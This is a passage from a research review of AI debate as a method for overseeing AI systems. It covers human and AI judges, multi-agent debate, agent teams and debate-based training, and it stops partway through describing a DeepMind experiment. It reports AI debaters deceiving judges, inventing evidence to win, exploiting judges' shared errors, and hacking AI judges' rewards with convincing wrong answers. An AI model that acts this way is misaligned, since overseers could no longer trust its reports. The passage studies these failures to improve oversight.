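Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy as a comparison, in which a single expert is assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant this as a worst case for training an AI on people's approval, since such an AI may learn to sound right when it is wrong. The comparison is harsh because people normally choose advisers who are right more than half the time.

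The 19 participants, most of them competitive debaters, took turns as experts and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months after they started collecting debates.

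The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant that an opponent could have quoted. Mistakes in debates had other causes. The honest debater had used the evidence poorly in 46% of them, and the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides in 33%. Requiring one more round would be an easy way to prevent some of the errors that came from stopping early.

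The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a weak debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a better result with stronger AI debaters. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debaters and consultants could again quote from a story the judge couldn't see. Software checked each quotation, and the researchers told judges to trust only those it had verified. Debate and consultancy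 both lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit.

Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a consultant and 60% with no help. Their confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Judges of fixed transcripts gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and examine the other questions further.

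Judges were as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could ask questions and comment after each round. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let a judge direct the debaters to whatever seems most doubtful. Perhaps the debaters were already arguing about the points that mattered. If so, an organisation could save its reviewers' time by showing them finished transcripts.

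People who judged a debate still did slightly worse than an AI that had read the story. When Khan and colleagues gave a model the full text and asked it for the answer, it was right 92.5% of the time on a similar set of questions. So if people know the AI is honest, a debate may only add errors. Debate is meant to protect people when they don't know whether the AI is telling the truth.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive AIs would be more misleading, this time with AI judges. The judges' accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. This supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on questions that a quotation can settle.

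An AI that argues without an opponent may be just as persuasive when it is wrong as when it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment with single persuaders in which people were significantly more persuasive when they argued for true claims, but AI models weren't. The models may have been persuasive enough to succeed with both true and false claims. An opponent may therefore matter more as AIs get better at persuasion.

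### Judges who already have an opinion

Reviewers often already have views about the decisions they check, unlike people reading about characters in an unfamiliar story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, or one copy argued for a randomly chosen side. In both setups, GPT-4o had reference sources to cite and the judges could ask questions.

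Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges finished 15 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, mainly because consultants talked many of them out of a correct answer. Among sceptics, the difference was about 5 points and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). A direct test of whether debate helps one group more than the other was also inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

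Debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. The published figures imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. The two procedures would break even with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, so debate would help only if the consultant were less reliable than that.

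### The 2026 experiment with 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on facts that most people don't know. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

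Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have or haven't developed supersonic aircraft, and then between two specific ones. In that example, the true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for early research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

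Next, the participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three rounds and up to 100 words per turn. In this example, the debater defending the true statement described Concorde, the British-French passenger jet. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The participant then chose again. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier debates how the debaters behaved.

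The researchers made sure that about half the participants started with the wrong general belief by randomly dropping responses from a group when it was too large. They also wrote the false statements to sound plausible. The starting accuracy of 41.3% therefore doesn't measure how much the public knows about these subjects. The design let the researchers count how many people a debate corrected or misled.

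They ran five versions of the experiment. In four of them, people answered the same question before and after hearing from the AIs:

| What people saw before answering again | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one side | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, with a group discussion to follow | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
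| Debate, with a discussion with two AIs to follow | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The last two columns are counts that follow from the published percentages. "Right after" is the answer people gave before any discussion began.

The paper's main result is a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). It comes from only 92 people, who happened to start with the lowest accuracy. The other two debate groups had done the same thing up to that point, so they belong in the estimate too. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer after the debate and 25 switching to the wrong one. This gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than the sixteen in the paper's summary.

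The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker here than in the earlier experiments. People who heard one AI were about ten points less accurate than those who saw a debate, but the consultancy group had only 80 people, so that gap has a standard error of about six points. Consultancy clearly raised people's confidence, from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed about the same. People who only saw a debate also became more confident, from 58 to 68, but their accuracy improved.

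Even after a debate, people were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the debate-only group, those who had started with the wrong general belief went from 20% right to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement. Confident judgements were more reliable, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Among people who rated their confidence at 75 or higher, 74% were right.

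Carro's participants may have done worse than Khan and colleagues' judges because they could check less of what the debaters said. Khan's debaters had to quote a real text, and Rahman's cited reference sources. Carro's debaters had no such requirement, and participants had been told not to look anything up. For example, if the debater for the false statement denied that Concorde was a success, the participant had only the two AIs' claims to go on. The three experiments also used different questions and judges, so this explanation is only plausible.

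The experiment also can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of learning facts. A person who had never heard of Concorde might have changed their answer after reading one accurate sentence about it. Testing this would require a group that read the same facts without the argument, much like Parrish and colleagues' workers who saw only the quotations.

In the fifth version, 89 people answered a different question on the same topic after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their earlier question. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of the debate carried over to the new question, because accuracy was close to that of the debate-only group. But after correction for multiple tests, the result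 was not significantly different from guessing (*p* = 1.0), so it provides no evidence that people applied what they had learned.

#### Votes and discussions

The highest accuracy came from combining several people's answers. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had seen the same debate. When each group decided by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

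The researchers formed these groups afterwards, counting answers that people had given separately as votes. Weighting the votes by confidence made little difference, producing 47 right answers out of 72 instead of 45. The ordinary vote did about as well as expected for three people who are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, since a majority of them would be right about 63% of the time.

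The outcome depended much more on what the group's members believed at the start. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with the right general belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the wrong one.

Talking to one another didn't make the judges more accurate. In the groups that held a real discussion, accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An organisation that wants several reviewers' opinions may do just as well by collecting them separately, which is also cheaper.

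Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably already had most of these facts, so debate could add little.

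### Arguments too long to refute

Halving a dispute works only if the honest debater knows which half contains the error. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that the method can fail when a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that its opponent has no short, simple reply. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

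For example, an AI might present 1,000 calculations to show that a bridge design is safe. Its opponent has seen a scale model of the bridge collapse, so it knows the conclusion is wrong but not which calculation contains the error. If each round of the debate halves the set of calculations and the opponent has to guess which half contains the error, its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. A judge who accepts any argument without an identified flaw will approve the bridge, but rejecting every long argument would mean rejecting sound ones too.

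In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around this. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find the false one. Under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent.

One condition is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and the bridge argument may not meet it. If all 1,000 calculations have to be right and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the argument has a 37% chance of being right. If each has a 99.99% chance, the argument has a 90% chance. Hardly anyone could tell whether a particular calculation's chance was 99.9% or 99.99%.

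The experiments with human judges provide little evidence about this problem. A few quotations could usually settle a question about a short story, and Carro and colleagues' questions required knowledge more than long chains of reasoning. Debate could work well on all of these questions and still fail on a large piece of software or a scientific proof.

### Errors that judges share

A debater can also win by exploiting a mistake that people reliably make. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this risk in 2018. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a false opening statement that the judge agrees with may be hard to dislodge. Michael and colleagues also found that the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong.

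Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showing that judges' systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, a problem called judge hacking. Random mistakes are less of a problem because a debater can't plan around them. Narrowing a dispute to one small step could make judge hacking easier, since the debater needs only one step that people get wrong. For instance, many people greatly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive for a rare disease has it, so a debater could win with a false conclusion by steering the dispute to that estimate.

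As remedies, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, or identifying and avoiding the kinds of question that people can't judge. Voudouris and colleagues also think juries of varied people might help. But a jury corrects a mistake only if most of its members don't share it. In Carro and colleagues' study, groups with a mistaken majority still chose the wrong answer more than half the time after the debate.

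Those groups also faced a fairly easy test, because the debaters didn't know what their judges believed and nobody had trained them to find people's weak points. An AI rewarded for winning debates in front of thousands of judges might learn which errors they share. Carro and colleagues accept that their results describe typical debates and don't show how a jury would cope with the most misleading ones.

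### Decisions without two neat answers

Nearly every experiment gave judges two answers, exactly one of which was right. An agent's decisions rarely take this form. The developer whose website keeps logging customers out could choose among several fixes, each with drawbacks, or decide that none is good enough.

The original proposal is more flexible than the experiments. Irving and colleagues let the AIs choose their own answers, and both may give the same one. An AI can also argue that nobody can settle the question in the time available, and it wins if its opponent fails to show otherwise. For an agent that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues suggest a separate debate about each action. If the answer is a long document, each debater can show the judge just the part that matters to the dispute.

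Debating every action would be slow and would cause many false alarms. Suppose judges are right 88% of the time, whichever side is correct. If ten of an agent's 10,000 commands are dangerous, the judges will stop about nine of them but also refuse about 1,200 safe ones. Judges who knew that danger was rare would presumably refuse fewer, but debate still makes more sense for the few decisions that already look doubtful or could do serious harm. The judges' verdicts would be more accurate than the AI's own answers only if the AI were right less than 88% of the time.

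Some decisions also depend on many small considerations, none of which is decisive. A debate that follows one line of argument could give too much weight to the consideration it ends on. Irving and colleagues suggest that one AI should summarise all the evidence and the other should challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations simply add up, but are unsure about more complicated cases.

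In other cases, the right answer depends on what the person wants. Michael and colleagues point out that the debaters would then have to learn about the person's situation and goals, perhaps by asking before they choose their answers. This gives a debater another opportunity to manipulate the person, by persuading them to see the question in a way that leads to an answer against their own interests. The debater could do this without making any false statement for its opponent to refute.

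## AI models debating one another without a human judge

Several AI models, or several copies of one model, can discuss a question before a person sees the answer. The answer they reach is usually more accurate than one model's first attempt. But in most controlled comparisons, collecting independent answers and taking the most common one works about as well or better, and needs less computation.

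### One question over two rounds

Most later studies follow the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer, and this step can repeat for several rounds. A majority vote or another model's summary combines the final answers into one. Unlike in debates that people judge, nobody has to assign sides, and the copies may agree from the start.

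Debate between copies of one model is a form of self-debate. The term "multi-agent debate" covers debate between copies and between different models, although most participants only answer questions and have no tools. They are called "members" here to avoid confusion with agents that act.

In one example, two copies of ChatGPT had to count the gems in a chest. It held 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

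| Stage | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 225, after guessing at the number of rubies | 595 |
| After one exchange | 560, from 140 rubies but only 245 emeralds | 595 |
| After two exchanges | 595 | 595 |

The correct answer is 595, including 140 rubies and 280 emeralds. In the first exchange, the first copy adopted the correct number of rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds. In the second, it said it agreed with the other solution but showed no new working, so a reader can't tell whether it checked the sum or accepted the other answer without checking.

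Du and colleagues reported that debate improved reasoning and factual accuracy. On 100 arithmetic problems, one copy of the model was right 67% of the time, a vote among three copies 69%, and a debate among three copies 82%. On 100 school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which is impossible with a vote. The copies also sometimes converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

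### A vote with the same amount of computation

That comparison favoured debate by giving it more computation. The vote used three answers, while three copies that answer and then revise produce at least six and also have to read one another's work. A fair test would give both methods the same amount. Debate's four-point lead on school mathematics was also small enough to be due to chance.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a vote over nine independent answers with debates in which three small models answered three times each. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on a broad knowledge exam and 5.7 on common-sense questions, but it had no advantage over the nine-answer vote. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote, mostly because the models kept rereading the discussion.

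*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared voting with debate at 980 matched combinations of settings and token budgets. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them, and debate did significantly better in only 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest when the token budget was small, because debating models used tokens to read each other's answers that they could have used for reasoning.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that voting could beat debate even with less computation. They tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. Qwen's entire gap came from the arithmetic set, where voting scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods were level for Qwen, while voting still led by about two points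 for Llama.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect no gain from talking. Suppose a member gives the right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong answer a weight of 1, so it answers correctly 75% of the time. It sees another copy's answer and adds 1 to the weight of whatever that copy said. If the copy was right, the member's chance of answering correctly rises to 4/5, and if the copy was wrong, it falls to 3/5. The copy is right 75% of the time, so the average is

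0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.75,

exactly where it started. A quantity whose expected value stays the same at every step is called a martingale. Individual members may change their minds, but their average accuracy doesn't improve.

The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. That is reasonable for models that only count opinions, but it leaves out the possibility that a good argument might win, which is the reason for having a debate. When Choi and colleagues changed the procedure so that correct answers had more influence, debate improved.

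### Where debate did better

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results across 13 sets of questions and nine models. On text questions, ordinary debate beat a vote over five answers by 0.5 to 1.3 points for four models and lost by 0.2 for a fifth. On questions with images, debate won by two to five points, but the vote was a weak baseline there, since a single direct answer beat it for four of the five models tested. The comparison also used each method's usual settings rather than giving both the same amount of computation.

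*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* by Wu, Li and Li (2025) reports the largest gains from debate, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has players who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either, and the solver must work out from their statements which is which. Three models first solved the whole puzzle, then argued about one player at a time. The share of the group's solutions that were fully correct rose from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four players, and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight.

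A stronger model broke ties at the end, which may have raised the group's score. Tie-breaking can't explain why individual members also improved, from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles. However, the members reasoned much more in the debate than in their first attempt, and the experiment had no comparison group that reasoned as much without debating. A vote over more first attempts would probably have helped little, since those attempts were usually wrong. One good model working through the players one by one might have done much better.

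### Right answers abandoned

Debate does harm when models treat agreement as evidence without checking the reasons behind it. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten different groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Accuracy was lower after debate in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, although many of the changes were small.

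All ten groups of models did worse on common-sense questions when they debated. On a broad knowledge exam, the score of a group with one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. School mathematics was the exception, with six of the ten groups improving, perhaps because models can check each other's arithmetic more easily than each other's general knowledge.

Models changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried telling the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but that didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong and in many cases increased them.

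On the logic puzzles, a member that began on the side of a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When a member faced a wrong majority, the result depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as little as 3.6%. Overturning a wrong majority contributed more to the final score than any other change, but it was rare.

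Sometimes a model still has the right answer after the discussion but is outvoted. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) tries to correct this by deciding when to overrule the majority. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's mistakes, and in 17, at least one model had given the right answer but the final step did not select it.

### Errors that copies share

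A vote works by letting right members outnumber wrong ones, so it fails when the members are wrong together. Suppose each of *K* members is wrong on a share *ε* of questions, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two members' errors. A correlation of 0 means that they err independently, and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give the variance of the panel's error as

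*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]/*K*.

The variance measures how much the share of wrong members changes from question to question. When it is low, the wrong members are a fairly steady minority that a vote can overrule, but a panel with high variance tends to be almost all right or almost all wrong. For one member, the variance is *ε*(1 − *ε*), so the rest of the formula is the fraction of that variance that remains after adding members.

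| Correlation between errors | Variance left with five members | Accuracy of their vote if each is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

The last column assumes yes/no questions and a simple pattern of errors. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, all five members give the same answer on 80% of questions and err independently on the rest. Adding members hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave 80% of the variance.

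Correlations this high do occur. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had one model play an advocate, a subject expert and a sceptic. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across six sets of questions. Giving a model a different role evidently does little to change what it gets wrong.

Debate can make AI models more likely to agree on a wrong answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested groups of three AI members that either debated or reconsidered their own answers the same number of times. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong verdict or answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. By the end of the debate, little independence remained between the members.

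### Different models, opposition and checkable evidence

Using different models in a debate can reduce shared errors. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of initial majority answers that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. But a weak model in a mixed team may mislead a strong one. Li and colleagues found that mixed teams usually scored between the best and the worst single-model teams.

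Better models may also differ less from one another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research that found correlated errors across models, with stronger correlations among more capable ones. Laddha and colleagues saw the practical effect when models marked answers as right or wrong. The best vote among three strong models was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best model alone. None of their debates was more accurate than its strongest member alone.

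Telling one model to disagree is a less reliable remedy. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the sceptic and the advocate made fairly different errors on one set of questions (correlation 0.29) but almost identical errors on another (0.98). In *M3MAD-Bench*, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38% accuracy on text questions when an assigned supporter debated an assigned opponent, compared with 51% when it gave one direct answer.

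In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at assigning models opposing sides. Two models debated whether an AI's answer contained an error, and a model judged the debate. The researchers used the F2 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct and gives more weight to finding errors. In ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0 and debate aimed at consensus scored 82.1. Competitive debate scored 62.1, as debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims to win.

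The researchers' own procedure scored 83.5. Debaters are told to add missing evidence, admit when the other side is right and look for weaknesses in their own claims. They must also support claims with quotations, which software checks against the source. This procedure beat voting even when the vote used 28 model calls, so more computation alone doesn't explain the gain. It worked best with two models of similar ability. When GPT-4o-mini had a much weaker partner, the pair scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

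The F2 score gives false alarms less weight than missed errors. If 60% of the answers contained an error, a checker that flagged every answer would score 88. On F1, which weighs the two equally, a single run of the new procedure scored 76.3 and GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.9. The results are still encouraging for the use of checkable evidence, which also helped people judge debates. However, the improvement was modest, and the procedure changed several things at once.

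### Teams of agents reviewing one another

Mutual criticism also has a mixed record among agents that carry out work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to trade for savings.

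A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers tried having separate agents review each programmer's work, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. It worked better to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to fix any part of the software, or to have the manager write a document of safety requirements.

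| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The last column supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, in which everyone leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the finished system on real data and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. The document seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious.

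A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave smaller gaps of 3 to 17 points. Combining the lead and the document was again the most reliable remedy, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. All the agents were Claude models, and the researchers treated the single agent's choice as the standard, though someone who cared more about cost might prefer the ordinary team's choice.

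### What the reviewer receives

None of these experiments had people review an answer that models had already debated, so the effect on a reviewer's decisions is unknown. The measurements do show that the reviewer should expect more cases where all the models agree on a wrong answer. They also suggest that a reviewer who sees only the final answer loses useful information.

Suppose three AI models each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and err independently. Their first answers all match on 52% of questions, and those answers are right 98% of the time. On the other 48%, the majority is right 80% of the time, so a reviewer who sees the first answers knows to check these more closely. If discussion then leads every model to adopt the majority's answer, overall accuracy stays at about 90%, but every answer is unanimous and the reviewer can't tell which ones are more likely to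 be wrong. Initial agreement among copies of one model would be a less reliable sign of accuracy, because their errors aren't independent.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that the first answers are worth recording. Copies of ChatGPT tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain of a fact, yet each copy expressed high confidence when asked. It was also hard to change a copy's answer when the other copies had given the same one from the start.

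The tone of a debate is a poor guide to how seriously the models considered the alternatives. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies when instructed to be friendly, depending on the team, and in 10 to 19% when instructed to be hostile. Yet they ended with the option they had first chosen in 92 to 97% of comparisons. The questions have no right answer, so keeping an opinion wasn't an error, but a reader could easily mistake staged disagreement for a real test of the answer.

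How people would respond is conjecture. They might count three agreeing copies of the same model as three separate opinions, much as the radiologists in an earlier experiment treated an AI's prediction as independent of the X-ray they were both reading. They might also check less because the answer seems already reviewed. On the other hand, a reviewer who reads the whole exchange could find an objection they would have missed, or recognise a right answer that the models voted down. That would require reading several models' reasoning over several rounds, and many reviewers already skip parts of a single agent's log.

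## Training models by debate before a weaker AI judge

A developer can train a model by debate, rewarding it when it convinces a judge despite a critic's objections. In the most thorough experiment so far, which used mathematics problems, adding a critic made it harder for the model to fool its AI judge, and the model became slightly better at mathematics. But the critic also learned to fool the judge, so the researchers had to keep its objections short.

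### Why an AI takes the judge's place

In the original debate proposal, the judge was a person. That is impractical in training, where a model makes many thousands of attempts and each needs a score. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, that a single attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens. Researchers therefore use an AI judge. They usually choose one less capable than the debaters, to represent a person overseeing a system that is better at the task.

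An AI judge is an imperfect substitute for a person. It doesn't get tired or worry about who will take the blame. It often comes from the same family of models as the debaters, so it may share their blind spots and lack some of the knowledge a person would have. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people but misled a small AI model. Experiments with AI judges can show that a weaker model is able to supervise a stronger one, but not that a person could.

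Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to be more than substitutes for human judges, because they think companies will use current models to score the next generation's answers during training. People would then write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the procedure, instead of judging each answer. If Brown-Cohen and Kenton are right, these experiments test an arrangement that developers may use, and the human reviewer's main task would be to check whether the AI judge is still reliable.

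### AI judges without training

Researchers first tested whether debate helps an AI judge when the debaters aren't trained to win. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. On questions where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate also made GPT-3.5 more accurate than when it answered alone, but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. It lowered accuracy when the judge was very weak or was the same model as the debaters.

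The same experiments had more encouraging results for debate as a training method. When a lone consultant chose which answer to defend, it convinced judges about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. Training a model on those verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

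*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent helps. In its version of debate, a model proposes a solution to a coding problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge, which can also see the problem, then decides whether the solution is right. The researchers averaged how well the judges identified right solutions and how well they identified wrong ones, so a judge couldn't score well by accepting everything.

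Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and had no detectable effect in the other two. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three pairings where debate helped, and about as good in the other two. The debaters solved more problems than the judges did in all five pairings, so that advantage alone wasn't enough to make debate help.

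In the successful pairings, the judges also nearly always checked the solution for themselves. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts with consultancy but in only 31% with debate, as it began to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones involved the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer could test both conditions on a sample of problems before relying on a critic.

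Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight would work as the gap in capability between the overseer and the other AI widens. They measured the gap in Elo points, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. On most of their question sets, more capable models were better judges but not much better at winning debates. They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points above the judge, allowing for a chain of intermediate models that each oversee the next. The chance was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games, such as finding malicious code. Debate's chance of success fell further for stronger models.

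The way an answer is presented can also shift an AI judge's threshold for accepting it. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the five AI reviewers together wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when they saw no trace and 60% when they saw a detailed one. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones (*d′*) did not fall comparably. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described reduced these false rejections, but three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the trace became more detailed. If such a judge provided the rewards in training, a model might learn to leave out a thorough account of its work because including one would lower its reward.

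### What happens without a critic

A model that trains on a judge's verdicts can improve its score by solving more problems or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with AI judges that couldn't see the correct answers. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. One model worked out each number correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and one of the strongest judges accepted the answer.

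The two judges that the smaller model fooled most completely ended up accepting nearly all its answers to new problems, while its accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 9% with one judge and to 2% with the other.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be harder to fool in the long run (correlation −0.69 across 12 pairings of model and judge). Wang found no clear sign that the gap in ability between the model and the judge had a separate effect. But 12 pairings are too few to settle the question, and almost all of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

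### Google DeepMind's experiment

The research paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post tests whether a critic can prevent this kind of reward hacking when the judge is weaker than the model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on an AI judge's rewards.) Each round of debate worked as follows:

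1. The model acts as the solver. It reasons privately, then writes out a solution with a final answer.
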